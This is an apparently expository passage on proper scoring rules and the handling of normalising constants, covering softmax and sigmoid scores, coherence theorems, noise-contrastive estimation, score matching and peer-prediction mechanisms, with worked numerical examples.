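$$D(p \,\|\, x) = D(p \,\|\, x/t) + (t - 1 - \ln t).$$

The divergence on the right measures the error in the proportions, and the bracket measures the error in the total. A report of all ones has a penalty of 0.30 for its proportions and 0.90 for its total of 3. Ten times the honest report has the correct proportions, so its whole penalty of 6.70 comes from the total. Small errors in the total have little effect, and a report 10% too large loses only about 0.005.

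If the forecaster keeps her proportions and adjusts only the scale, she scores best with a total of one, which makes the bracketed term zero. Penalising the total therefore gives the same score as dividing by it, once she has chosen the best scale. Senetaire and colleagues use this to train models whose total would take too much computation.

Sometimes the total is worth learning. Kiêu and Adamczyk-Chauvat (2015), in *Pseudolikelihood inference for Gibbsian T-tessellations... and point processes*, fit models of random mosaics, in which line segments divide a region into polygons. They compare the rates at which cells split and segments shift, and these rates have no fixed total. Using the extended divergence, they obtain an objective of logarithms minus total rates, whose expected value is highest only at the true parameters. Forcing the rates to sum to one would have lost the information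 about how often the changes happen.

### Softmax, separate events and homogeneous scores

Neural networks that choose among exclusive outcomes usually use softmax to make their reported probabilities sum to one. If a network's raw values for three outcomes are all equal, it reports a probability of one third for each, and its logarithmic score is −1.099. Adding the same constant to every raw value doesn't change the probabilities, so training determines the probabilities but not the overall level of the raw values.

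Another repair treats each outcome as a separate yes/no question. With logarithmic scores, the payment when outcome $j$ happens is

$$\ln x_j + \sum_{k \neq j} \ln(1 - x_k).$$

Each reported probability now affects only the score on its own question. The expected score on question $k$ is $p_k \ln x_k + (1-p_k)\ln(1-x_k)$, which is highest at $x_k = p_k$. Honest reports have an expected total score of −1.436. Reporting 1 for all three outcomes gives a total of minus infinity, because two of them are certain not to happen.

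A network can implement this with one sigmoid per class, the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which independently maps each raw value to a number between 0 and 1. This suits labels that can apply together, such as "dog" and "beach" for the same photograph, because their probabilities need not sum to one. For exclusive outcomes, sigmoids and softmax have the same ideal output, but an imperfectly trained network with sigmoids can give probabilities that sum to more or less than one.

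Sigmoids turn the raw values 0.85, −1.39 and −2.20 into 70%, 20% and 10%, but softmax turns the same values into about 87%, 9% and 4%. Replacing the sigmoids with softmax after training therefore makes the forecast more confident than the one the training score rewarded.

The quadratic score also works one outcome at a time, and a blog post, *Better prediction of probabilities through auctions*, explains why. For each outcome, the payer draws a price at random between 0 and 1. If the forecaster's number for that outcome is above the price, she buys a ticket at that price, which pays 1 if the outcome happens. She wants to buy exactly when the price is below her probability, so she should report that probability. Averaged over the random prices, her payment is $x_j - \tfrac12\sum_k x_k^2$, or half the quadratic score. If she reports 1 for each of three outcomes, she buys all three tickets for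 an average total of 1.50. Exactly one of them pays 1, so she loses 0.50 on average.

The remaining repair gives up on learning the total. A homogeneous score does not change when the forecaster multiplies all her numbers by the same positive factor:

$$s(cx; j) = s(x; j) \quad \text{for every } c > 0.$$

The spherical score is already homogeneous, meaning that multiplying every number in the report by the same positive constant doesn't change the score. Any other score becomes homogeneous if the payer first divides the report by its total, and Dawid and colleagues give such a version of Brier's score. Kanamori and Takenouchi restate a theorem that every proper homogeneous score consists of the slopes of a convex function $G$ that satisfies $G(cx) = c\,G(x)$ for positive $c$. For the spherical score, $G$ is the report's Euclidean length, which doubles when every number in the report doubles.

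A strictly proper homogeneous score recovers the forecaster's belief only up to a common scale factor. For a single list of exclusive outcomes, this is enough, because the payer can divide the reported numbers by their total to get the probabilities. If the total itself has a meaning, as it does for the mosaic rates, that information is lost.

| Repair | Honest | All ones | Ten times honest | What the best report recovers |
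|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax or division by the total, then the logarithmic score | −0.802 | −1.099 | −0.802 | the belief, after division |
| Separate yes/no logarithmic scores | −1.436 | −∞ | outside the allowed range | each probability on its own |
| Logarithmic score with a charge for the total | −0.802 | −2.000 | −7.499 | the belief, including its total |
| Spherical score | 0.735 | 0.577 | 0.735 | the belief up to scale |

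Some homogeneous scores avoid the total by using ratios of the reported numbers. Dawid and colleagues show that such a score cannot depend only on the number reported for the realised outcome, because a single number gives no ratio. It must also use the numbers for some neighbouring outcomes. *A Note on Bayesian Model Selection for Discrete Data* (2017) gives the example of a count, where the neighbours of 5 are 4 and 6.

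Kanamori and Takenouchi's construction yields many such scores. One choice pays, for each neighbour $k$ of the outcome $j$ that happened,

$$\frac{x_j}{x_k} - \frac12\Bigl(\frac{x_k}{x_j}\Bigr)^2.$$

For a pair of neighbours, the expected payment is highest when the reported ratio equals the ratio of the forecaster's two beliefs. If sun is a neighbour of cloud and cloud is a neighbour of rain, the forecaster does best to report ratios of 3.5 for sun to cloud and 2 for cloud to rain. The payer can then work out 7:2:1 without comparing sun and rain directly. But if the payer compares only sun and cloud, the number for rain doesn't affect the payment and can be anything. Such a score therefore recovers the ratios between all the outcomes only if the comparisons link them all together.

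### Why a coherent forecast always beats an incoherent one

With separate yes/no scores, nobody has to enforce the sum-to-one constraint, but a forecaster who violates it scores worse in every outcome than she could have. Suppose she reports 60% for rain and 60% for no rain, and the payer applies the quadratic penalty to each number. If it rains, her loss is $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$, and it is the same if it doesn't. If she had reported 50% for each, her loss would have been 0.50 in either case.

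*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves this in general. It calls a set of forecasts coherent if some single probability distribution agrees with all of them. Suppose the payer applies a continuous, strictly proper yes/no score to each event and adds up the results. Then for every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set earns more in every possible outcome. No other set earns at least as much as a coherent one in every outcome.

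The proof treats a forecast as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities reported for rain and for no rain. The two possible outcomes are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts form the straight segment between them. The quadratic loss is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the outcome that occurs. The report (0.6, 0.6) lies off the segment, and the nearest point on the segment is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras's theorem, moving there reduces the loss by 0.02, the squared length of the move, whichever outcome occurs. For other scores, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with the score's Bregman divergence, and Pythagoras's theorem with an inequality.

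Dividing the reported probabilities by their total makes a forecast coherent, but it does not generally give the nearest coherent forecast or guarantee a better score. Suppose a forecast gives 80% for rain and 40% for no rain, with losses of 0.20 if it rains and 1.00 if it doesn't. The nearest coherent forecast is 70% and 30%, which lowers the losses to 0.18 and 0.98. Dividing by 1.2 instead gives about 67% and 33%, which raises the loss if it rains to 0.22.

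Coherence also applies to overlapping events. Predd and colleagues consider one event contained in another, as heavy rain is contained in rain. A forecaster who gives the narrower event 95% and the wider one 55% is incoherent, even though the two probabilities need not sum to one. Forecasts of 60% and 90% have a lower loss in all three possible cases: 0.17 instead of 0.205 if it rains heavily, 0.37 instead of 1.105 if it rains less heavily, and 1.17 instead of 1.205 if it doesn't rain.

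The idea goes back to Bruno de Finetti. According to *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014), he distinguished two senses of coherence. In one, the forecasts are prices, and they are coherent if no finite set of contracts at those prices guarantees a loss. Someone who pays 0.60 for a ticket on rain and 0.60 for a ticket on no rain spends 1.20 for a certain payout of 1. In the other, the forecasts are coherent if no rival set of forecasts beats them in every case under Brier's score. In 1982, Dennis Lindley extended the result about scores to many other scoring rules, but his version first transforms the forecasts, a step that Predd and colleagues removed.

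### What the theorem assumes

The version by Predd and colleagues requires a finite list of events and a continuous score that is a sum over those events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) draws on later work by Pettigrew and Nielsen to give a stronger version that does not require the score to be a sum.

Strict properness must also now require that a forecaster with coherent beliefs expects a lower score from any report other than those beliefs, including an incoherent one. The ordinary logarithmic score does not meet this requirement, and the theorem's conclusion does not hold for it. Reporting a probability of 1 for both rain and no rain scores 0 whichever happens, which is higher than the score of any coherent forecast that gives both outcomes a positive probability. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results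 for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) makes the requirement explicit by defining properness relative to a set of permitted forecasts, which may include incoherent ones.

The theorem guarantees that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower loss whatever the outcome. Other coherent forecasts can still do worse than the incoherent one. On a wet day, a forecast of 60% for both rain and no rain loses 0.52, while the coherent forecast of 30% for rain and 70% for no rain loses 0.98.

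### What philosophers dispute

Philosophers have used the theorem to argue for probabilism, the view that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. They argue that it is irrational to keep a set of beliefs if another set would be more accurate however the world turned out. Most critics accept the mathematics but question whether it shows that keeping such beliefs is irrational.

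The coherent forecasts that beat an incoherent one depend on the score. For the forecast of 80% for rain and 40% for no rain, the coherent forecasts that do better under the quadratic score whether or not it rains put rain between 68.4% and 70.7%. Under separate logarithmic scores, the range is 69.3% to 71.7%. A forecast of 70% works for both, but the theorem does not guarantee a common replacement in general. Without one, someone unsure which score measures accuracy might reasonably keep the original forecast. Someone paying for forecasts avoids this problem by announcing the score in advance.

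Easwaran and Fitelson object that the replacement can conflict with the evidence. Suppose someone knows that a trick coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, but assigns 70% to heads and 60% to tails. The coherent forecasts that beat hers under the quadratic score however the coin lands put heads between about 53% and 57%, which contradicts the 70% she knows to be right. The obvious correction is to keep heads at 70% and lower tails to 30%. This scores worse than her original forecast if the coin lands tails, but at the known odds it cuts her expected loss from 0.51 to 0.42. The objection is a good reason not to read the theorem as advice on how to revise a belief, but it is a much weaker defence of the 60% for tails.

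The inference also fails when the forecast influences the outcome. In one philosophical example, a mind-reader controls whether a statement is true. If someone assigns 80% to the statement and 10% to its negation, she makes it true, which gives a quadratic loss of 0.05. For any other beliefs, she makes it false if the person assigns it more than 50% and true otherwise, so the loss is at least 0.25. The most accurate beliefs available are therefore incoherent. Joyce and Pettigrew accept that the argument covers only cases without such influence. Konek and Levinstein hold that different principles apply to beliefs and actions, and Caie treats such examples as a reason to abandon the argument.

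Levinstein questions whether each event's weight in the total score can stay fixed. For example, you might care about someone's health only if you meet them. If the weights vary with the outcome, the total score is no longer strictly proper and the argument from the theorem fails. Similarly, dividing by a gap that depends on the weather can make a skill score improper.

The theorem also assumes a fixed list of questions. Forecasts of 50% for rain and 50% for no rain lose 0.50 together, but a forecaster who gives only the first loses 0.25. Averaging the loss per question does not fix this, because she can then answer a single question whose answer is certain, such as whether it will either rain or not rain, and lose nothing. Jennifer Carr began the study of such comparisons between different sets of questions. Anyone paying for forecasts therefore has to choose the questions, or a coherent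 and perfectly accurate forecast may still be trivial.

The sum-to-one constraint assumes that exactly one of the listed outcomes will happen. Robbie Williams studied logics in which a statement can be neither true nor false, and argued that the ideal degree of belief in such a statement is zero. Under the quadratic score, forecasts for a statement and its negation can then add up to less than one even though no other pair of forecasts scores better in every case. The same applies to a football match that may be abandoned, if the payer would then count both "home win" and "no home win" as false. Forecasts of 60% and 30% are coherent there, because the remaining 10% is the chance that the match is abandoned.

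## Fitting models whose normalising constant is unknown

When there are three outcomes, a payer can check a report's total by adding three numbers. A statistical model of images also gives a number to every possible outcome, but there are $2^{784}$ (about $10^{236}$) possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, too many to add up. The modeller can compute the number for any one image, but not the sum over all images, which is the normalising constant needed to turn that number into a probability.

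The model is now the reporter and the data are the outcomes. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the unnormalised number for outcome $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters. The probability (or density, for continuous data) is $f(x;\theta)/Z(\theta)$, where $Z(\theta)$ is the sum or integral of $f$ over all possible $x$. The average logarithmic score on $n$ observations, which statisticians call the average log-likelihood, is

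$$\frac1n\sum_i \ln f(x_i;\theta) \;-\; \ln Z(\theta).$$

Maximum likelihood chooses the $\theta$ that maximises this. The first term is easy to compute, but the second is a problem because it changes with $\theta$ and so must be known, at least approximately, at every step of the search.

### A flat function wins when the constant is missing

The function $f(x;\theta) = \exp(-\theta x^2/2)$, with $\theta \ge 0$, is a bell curve centred on zero that gets narrower as $\theta$ grows. Its normalising constant is known to be $Z(\theta) = \sqrt{2\pi/\theta}$. Gutmann (2016) uses this model in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation and its Generalizations* to show how the two terms of the log-likelihood balance each other.

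Suppose the observations have a mean square of 4. Without the constant, the average score is $-2\theta$, which is highest at $\theta = 0$. The function is then 1 for every $x$, the continuous version of writing 1 beside every outcome. With the constant, the average score is

$$-2\theta - \tfrac12 \ln\frac{2\pi}{\theta},$$

whose slope is $-2 + 1/(2\theta)$. The best value is $\theta = 0.25$, a bell curve with variance 4, which matches the data.

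| $\theta$ | Constant dropped | Constant included | Hyvärinen's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −∞ | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.20 | −2.27 | 0.080 |
| 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.11 | 0.125 |
| 1 | −2.00 | −2.92 | −1.000 |

The last column comes from a score that doesn't use the constant but still peaks at 0.25. This score is derived below, under score matching.

The older remedy is to estimate the effect of the constant by sampling. The slope of $\ln Z$ is an average over the model's distribution, so comparing the data with samples from the model gives an estimate of the log-likelihood's slope. In the example, this slope is half the difference between the model's mean square and the data's, or $\tfrac12(1/\theta - 4)$. At $\theta = 1$ the model's samples have a mean square of 1, below the data's 4, so $\theta$ should fall.

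Drawing the samples is hard when the model is complicated. The usual technique, Markov chain Monte Carlo, produces them by taking a long series of small random steps. Senetaire and colleagues explain that these chains often need to be very long, and that cutting them short biases the slope. Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, uses short chains anyway because they are faster, so its slope is biased.

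### Learning the constant by telling data from noise

Plain likelihood fails if the unknown constant is treated as one more parameter. In the model $\ln p_m(x) = -\theta x^2/2 + c$, the fitted $c$ should equal $-\ln Z(\theta)$. But for data with a mean square of 4, the average score is $-2\theta + c$, which grows without limit as $c$ increases.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, keep the extra parameter but change the question. Their method has four steps:

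1. Choose a noise distribution with a known density $p_n$, such as a normal distribution.
2. Draw $\nu$ noise points for every data point and mix the two sets.
3. For each point $u$, use the model to compute the probability that it came from the data:
$$h(u) = \frac{p_m(u)}{p_m(u) + \nu\, p_n(u)}.$$
4. Adjust $\theta$ and $c$ together to maximise the logarithmic score on the labels "data" and "noise", which is the average of $\ln h$ over the data plus $\nu$ times the average of $\ln(1-h)$ over the noise.

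Raising $c$ increases $h$, the model's probability that a point is data, everywhere. This improves the score on data points but now worsens it on noise points. Suppose the data are normal with variance 4, and the noise is standard normal with $\nu = 1$. Near $x = 0$ the data have density 0.20 and the noise 0.40, so one point in three is data. With the correct $c$ of −1.61, the model gives $h = 0.33$ there, and the average score on nearby points is −0.64. With $c = 0$ it gives $h = 0.71$, and the score falls to −0.95.

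The sum-to-one constraint now applies to the label instead of the model, since each point is either data or noise and the probabilities $h$ and $1-h$ add up to one whatever $c$ is. The logarithmic score is therefore strictly proper for predicting the label, and the true probability that a point $u$ is data determines the value of $p_m(u)$, including its scale. Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the only maximum is the true density, so the fitted model integrates to one without a constraint requiring it.

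That result holds only if there is noise wherever there are data. If the noise is confined to negative numbers, for example, the model learns nothing about positive data. The choice of noise also affects accuracy. If the noise looks nothing like the data, the model can tell them apart without learning much about the data's structure. Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend noise that is easy to sample, has a density one can write down, and resembles the data in some respect, such as its covariance. They also recommend using as much noise as the available computing power allows.

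If the model is already normalised and the noise has the same distribution as the data, the variance of the estimates in large samples is $1 + 1/\nu$ times that of maximum likelihood, where $\nu$ is the number of noise points per data point. The variance is therefore double with equal numbers of noise and data points, and 10% higher with ten noise points per data point. As $\nu$ grows without limit, the choice of noise distribution stops affecting the variance.

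*Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010), which proposed the method, reported simulations in which it offered the best trade-off between computing time and accuracy, ahead of score matching, contrastive divergence and maximum likelihood with the normalising constant estimated by sampling. The ranking depends partly on the test. The density in a similar comparison had sharp corners, and Gutmann notes that score matching does badly when the density is not smooth. The method also works at scale, and Gutmann describes using it to fit a model with more than 200,000 parameters to 70 million image patches of 1,024 pixels each.

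Others have found the noise harder to choose than the recommendations suggest. Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Pseudo-Spherical Contrastive Divergence*, observe that successful applications usually rely on carefully designed noise, sometimes from a second network trained alongside the model. (Contrastive learning of representations uses a related comparison for a different purpose.)

### Matching slopes instead of heights

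Taking the logarithm of $f/Z$ turns the constant into a separate term, $-\ln Z$, which does not depend on $x$. Differentiating with respect to $x$ removes it. In 2005 Aapo Hyvärinen proposed fitting a model by matching the slope of its log density to the slope of the data's log density, a method called score matching. If the data have density $p$ and the model has density $q$, the loss is

$$\tfrac12\, E_p\Bigl[\bigl((\ln p)' - (\ln q)'\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

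where $E_p$ is an average over the data's distribution and the prime marks a derivative with respect to $x$.

Nobody knows $(\ln p)'$ either, but it drops out. Expanding the square gives one term that does not involve the model, one that needs only the model's slopes at the data points, and the cross term $-E_p[(\ln p)'(\ln q)']$. Since $p\,(\ln p)' = p'$, the cross term is $-\int p'(\ln q)'\,dx$. Integration by parts turns it into $E_p[(\ln q)'']$, provided that $p\,(\ln q)'$ vanishes at both ends of the range. With the sign reversed so that higher is better, the score for an observation $x$ is

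$$s(x) = -(\ln q)''(x) - \tfrac12\bigl((\ln q)'(x)\bigr)^2.$$

In the bell-curve example the log density has slope $-\theta x$ and second derivative $-\theta$, so the score is $\theta - \theta^2x^2/2$. Its average over the data is $\theta - 2\theta^2$, which is highest at $\theta = 0.25$. The second derivative keeps the function from going flat, as the constant did before, because it adds more to the score when the curvature is greater.

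The formula can also give a closed-form estimate where maximum likelihood cannot. Parry and colleagues consider a normal variable with unknown mean $\theta$ and variance 1, where an instrument records a value $x$ with probability $k(x)$. The normalising constant is then an awkward integral involving $\theta$. With Hyvärinen's score, the estimate of $\theta$ is the average of the recorded values after subtracting from each the slope of $\ln k$ at that value. If $k(x) = e^x/(1+e^x)$, so that the instrument misses low values more often, the slope is $1/(1+e^x)$, and a recorded value of 0 counts as −0.5 in the average.

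Hyvärinen's score depends on the density and its first two derivatives at the point that occurred, which makes it a local score of order two. Parry and colleagues construct proper local scores of every even order and show that their construction gives none of odd order. It starts from a function of the density and its first $t$ derivatives and differentiates up to $t$ more times, so the order is $2t$. All their scores of order two or higher are homogeneous, so they can be computed without the normalising constant. Parry and colleagues expect order two to be the most useful in practice, since each higher order requires further derivatives.

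Even second derivatives take a lot of computation for a large network, and an image with 1,024 pixels requires one for each pixel. Yu and colleagues list several approximations, including one that checks the slopes only along randomly chosen directions. A variant called denoising score matching avoids second derivatives by adding noise to the data and modelling the noisy version, whose density is tractable. Senetaire and colleagues credit it with much of the recent success in generating images and video.

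The condition at the ends of the range is easy to overlook. Suppose the data are waiting times, which cannot be negative, and the model is $f(x;\theta) = e^{-\theta x}$ for $x \ge 0$. The slope of the log density is $-\theta$ and the second derivative is zero, so the score is $-\theta^2/2$ for every observation. The best $\theta$ is therefore 0 whatever the data are, which gives the flat function again. The score omits a boundary term from the integration by parts, equal to $\theta$ times the data's density at zero, that would have corrected the answer. Multiplying the squared gap between slopes by $x^2$ makes this term zero. The estimate is then twice the mean of $x$ divided by the mean of $x^2$. For exponential waiting times with a mean of 2, the mean of $x^2$ is 8 and the estimate is 0.5, the correct rate.

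Slopes also carry little information about how probability is divided between separate clusters. If 90% of the data lie in one cluster and 10% in another far away, a model that splits them equally has nearly the right slopes wherever there are data. Its slopes are noticeably wrong only in the gap between the clusters, where there are almost no observations. The same problem arises with discrete outcomes when a score compares neighbouring outcomes without linking them all together.

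Even when score matching converges to the right answer, it may need more data than maximum likelihood. In *The Hyvärinen scoring rule in Gaussian linear time series models*, Columbu, Mameli and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 simulations, each with 200 series of 50 observations. When each value was a multiple of the previous one plus noise, the score matching estimates lost much of their efficiency as the multiple approached one. For two other types of series, they did well and beat estimates based on the likelihood of neighbouring pairs. A modeller who can compute the normalising constant therefore has a good reason to use it.

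### A tangent to the logarithm

The self-normalised likelihood of Senetaire and colleagues keeps the constant but removes the logarithm around it. It rests on an identity that holds for every positive $z$:

$$\ln z = \min_\lambda \bigl(z e^{-\lambda} + \lambda - 1\bigr).$$

We can check this by setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero. This gives $ze^{-\lambda} = 1$, so $\lambda = \ln z$, and the bracket equals $1 + \ln z - 1 = \ln z$. Each $\lambda$ gives a straight line in $z$ that touches the logarithm at $z = e^\lambda$ and lies above it everywhere else.

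Replacing $\ln Z(\theta)$ in the average log-likelihood with the bracket, and writing $b$ for $\lambda$, gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i \ln f(x_i;\theta) - b - e^{-b}Z(\theta) + 1.$$

This is the logarithmic score with a penalty for the total, applied to the rescaled function $e^{-b}f$. It never exceeds the true log-likelihood, and equals it when $b = \ln Z(\theta)$. Maximising over $\theta$ and $b$ together therefore gives the maximum likelihood estimate and its normalising constant. In the example with $\theta = 0.25$, $Z(\theta)$ is 5.01 and $\ln Z(\theta)$ is 1.61. Setting $b = 1$ gives −2.34, $b = 2$ gives −2.18, and $b = 1.61$ gives the true log-likelihood of −2.11.

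The formula still contains the unknown $Z(\theta)$, but no longer inside a logarithm. Importance sampling estimates $Z$ by drawing points $y$ from a convenient distribution $q$, called the proposal, and averaging $f(y)/q(y)$. This average is correct in expectation even with a handful of points, but its logarithm is too low in expectation, so subtracting that logarithm during training overstates the likelihood. In the self-normalised version, the errors average out over many training steps, so under the usual conditions for such training it converges towards a maximum of the likelihood. Unlike the noise in noise-contrastive estimation, the proposal does not change which $\theta$ is best.

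The choice of proposal affects how long the search takes. With a standard normal proposal in the example, the ratio $f(y)/q(y)$ is proportional to $\exp(0.375\,y^2)$ at the correct $\theta$, so rare draws far from zero dominate the average and its variance is infinite. A normal proposal centred on zero needs a variance above 2 to avoid this, and one with variance 4 gives the exact constant from a single draw. In real problems the modeller does not know the right width in advance, and a mismatch that is mild in one dimension compounds over hundreds.

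Senetaire and colleagues compared their method with noise-contrastive estimation on four artificial two-dimensional datasets and on four tasks that involve predicting a number from an image, such as a steering angle or a cell count. In the image tasks, the normalising constant differs from image to image, so $b$ becomes a function of the image. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the estimated log-likelihoods over five runs, with both methods using a fixed normal distribution as the noise or proposal.

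| Data | Noise-contrastive | Self-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Funnel | −2.04 ± 0.25 | −1.81 ± 0.18 |
| Pinwheel | −1.00 ± 0.07 | −1.03 ± 0.07 |
| Checkerboard | −1.95 ± 0.03 | −1.90 ± 0.01 |
| Four circles | −2.12 ± 0.01 | −1.91 ± 0.02 |
| Steering angle | −3.65 ± 1.22 | −2.67 ± 1.37 |
| Cell count | −3.37 ± 0.40 | −2.70 ± 0.04 |
| Faces (UTKFaces) | −3.15 ± 0.11 | −2.97 ± 0.06 |
| Head pose (BIWI) | −11.02 ± 0.58 | −10.86 ± 1.02 |

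The self-normalised likelihood has the higher mean in seven of the eight rows, but the differences for funnel, pinwheel, steering angle and head pose are within the variation between runs. The two-dimensional models included a fixed normal factor to guarantee a finite normalising constant. Without it, noise-contrastive estimation scored higher on funnel (−1.89 against −2.01) as well as on pinwheel.

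The methods differ more clearly in how well they learn the normalising constant. A further check replaces the estimated constant with the one the model has learned, which can only lower the result. On cell counts, this lowered the self-normalised result from −2.70 to −2.73 and the noise-contrastive result from −3.37 to −9.68. In theory, noise-contrastive estimation should recover the constant, but in these runs its learned constant was often far off.

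Results in higher dimensions are less one-sided. On an eight-dimensional dataset of gas-sensor readings, the lower and upper estimates of the self-normalised model's log-likelihood were 5.73 and 7.74, a gap that reflects uncertainty about the constant. The best normalised model reached 10.08. On a 21-dimensional physics dataset, the two estimates nearly coincided at −19.2, but the best competing model scored −15.15. The evidence supports the method for problems where a simple proposal covers the data, but provides little information about whole images.

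### Spherical scores and Stein operators

The spherical score is homogeneous, so it seems made for this problem. Yu and colleagues train models with a family that contains it:

$$s(x) = \frac{f(x)^\gamma}{\bigl(\int f(y)^{\gamma+1}\,dy\bigr)^{\gamma/(\gamma+1)}}, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

The training objective is a rescaled logarithm of the average score. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the spherical score, and as $\gamma$ approaches zero the objective approaches maximum likelihood. The normalising constant cancels, but the denominator still contains an integral that is just as hard to compute, so training needs samples from the model, as contrastive divergence does.

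These scores resist bad data because points where the model's density is low contribute almost nothing to the average of $f^\gamma$, whereas the logarithmic score penalises them heavily. In one test, Yu and colleagues replaced 20% of the observations from a normal distribution with a narrow cluster elsewhere. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the clean distribution to the fitted one was 0.39 under contrastive divergence and 0.000006 with $\gamma = 1$. With 30% contamination, the divergence was 0.31 with $\gamma = 1$, and only $\gamma = 2$ kept it near zero.

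On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the family also produced better images than contrastive divergence. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better), fell from 37.9 with contrastive divergence to 29.8 with $\gamma = 1$. The best result, 28.0, came from $\gamma = -0.5$, for which the score may not be strictly proper. Strict properness guarantees the right answer when the model can represent the data exactly, which no model of photographs can do.

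*A unified approach for estimation of unnormalized models via Stein operators* (Nagai and Yano, 2026) derives several of these methods from one construction. It applies a linear operation to the density and divides the result by the density, so that the constant usually cancels, then applies a concave function to obtain a proper score. If the linear operation is differentiation, this leads to score matching. Summing over the possible values of one variable while holding the others fixed leads to pseudolikelihood, which scores the prediction of each variable from the rest and so replaces one enormous sum with many small ones. Noise-contrastive estimation also fits, but its operation integrates over the whole space, so the constant stays in the formula and has to be estimated as a parameter.

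Each of these scores yields a Stein operator, a rule that turns a function of the data into another function whose average is zero if the model is right. For the bell curve and score matching, the rule turns $g(x)$ into $g''(x) - \theta x\,g'(x)$. It turns $x^2$ into $2 - 2\theta x^2$, whose average over the data is $2 - 8\theta$. This average is zero at $\theta = 0.25$.

Nagai and Yano use these operators to determine when a score is as accurate as maximum likelihood in large samples. Maximum likelihood sets the average slope of the log density in $\theta$ to zero. The alternative score applies the operator to that slope before averaging, and sets the result to zero. In the example the slope is $1/(2\theta) - x^2/2$, and the operator multiplies it by $-2\theta$, so both methods solve the same equation. With several parameters, the operator may mix the slopes with one another, but full accuracy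 requires that it introduce no new functions. For a Boltzmann machine, a model of yes/no variables that interact in pairs, Nagai and Yano prove that pseudolikelihood is fully accurate with up to three variables, though at that size the constant is a sum of at most eight terms and can be computed directly.

### When the constant can safely be dropped

These methods are unnecessary if $Z$ does not depend on the parameters. The term $-\ln Z$ then shifts every candidate's score by the same amount, so leaving it out does not change which candidate is best.

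Least squares relies on this. Suppose a model predicts $m_\theta(x)$ for a quantity $y$, and the errors are normal with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$. The logarithmic score is

$$-\frac{(y - m_\theta(x))^2}{2\sigma^2} - \tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

Changing $\theta$ shifts the bell curve along the line without changing its area, so the last term is the same for every $\theta$. Minimising squared error is therefore maximum likelihood with the constant left out.

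If the fitting procedure also chooses $\sigma^2$ and the last term is still omitted, the score approaches its maximum of zero as $\sigma^2$ grows without limit, however bad the predictions are. A network that outputs a mean and a variance for each case can then score close to zero by giving the same mean and the same very large variance every time. With the term restored, the best common variance is the mean squared error. The bell curve $\exp(-\theta x^2/2)$ is the same problem with the prediction fixed at zero and $\theta = 1/\sigma^2$, so omitting its constant drove $\theta$ to zero.

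A modeller can safely estimate part of the spread if the normalising constant stays fixed. For two uncorrelated measurements with precisions (inverse variances) $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the constant is $2\pi/\sqrt{\theta_1\theta_2}$, which depends only on the product of the precisions. Suppose the mean squares are 4 and 1 and the product must equal 1. Minimising $4\theta_1 + \theta_2$ gives precisions of 0.5 and 2. Their ratio of one to four is correct, but the true precisions are 0.25 and 1, so the fit recovers the relative widths but not the overall scale.

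Fixing the variance does not always make the normalising constant independent of $\theta$. The instrument that misses low values records draws from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and variance 1, but it records a larger share of them when $\theta$ is high, so the constant depends on $\theta$. Ordinary least squares would estimate $\theta$ by the average of the recorded values, which is too high by the average of $1/(1+e^x)$ over those values.

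## Why paying for agreement rewards constant answers

Some questions have answers that the payer can never check. No later event shows whether a hotel was pleasant, and only a car's owners may know how often it breaks down. The payer then has to compare each person's report with what other people say.

Suppose a question has a hidden correct answer, its label, which is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Two reporters look into the question separately, and each sees the correct label 80% of the time. Given the label, their mistakes are independent. If both report what they saw, they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time.

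The simplest scheme, known as output agreement, pays each reporter 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A reporter who saw "yes" believes there is an 80% chance that the label is "yes", so the chance that her peer also saw "yes" is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

If a reporter's honest answer is "yes" and her peer is honest, she earns 0.68 on average by saying "yes" and 0.32 by saying "no". These payoffs swap if her honest answer is "no", so honesty is an equilibrium. But if both reporters say "yes" to everything, they always agree and each earns 1. Neither can gain by deviating alone, so this is also an equilibrium, and the payer learns nothing from their answers.

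Honesty may also not be an equilibrium under output agreement. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, describe a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers of a good product have a good experience 85% of the time, and buyers of a bad one 45% of the time. A buyer who has a bad experience still thinks the next buyer has a 54% chance of a good one. If she is paid for matching the next buyer's report, and expects that report to be honest, she will say her experience was good.

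### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller and colleagues solve this second problem by scoring a forecast of the peer's report. The payer must know the prior, meaning how likely each label is and how often people see each answer given the label. The mechanism, called peer prediction, then has four steps:

1. Each reporter privately tells the payer what she saw.
2. The payer picks another reporter as her peer.
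3. Using the prior, the payer works out how likely the peer is to give each answer if the first reporter has told the truth.
4. The payer treats these probabilities as the first reporter's forecast and applies a proper score to them, with the peer's actual report as the outcome.

The reporter never has to calculate a probability, because her report determines which forecast the payer will score. In the product example, the forecast gives a 71% chance that the peer will say "good" if she says "good", and a 54% chance if she says "bad". A buyer who had a bad experience believes the chance is 54%, so under the logarithmic score she expects a score of −0.69 from telling the truth and −0.75 from lying.

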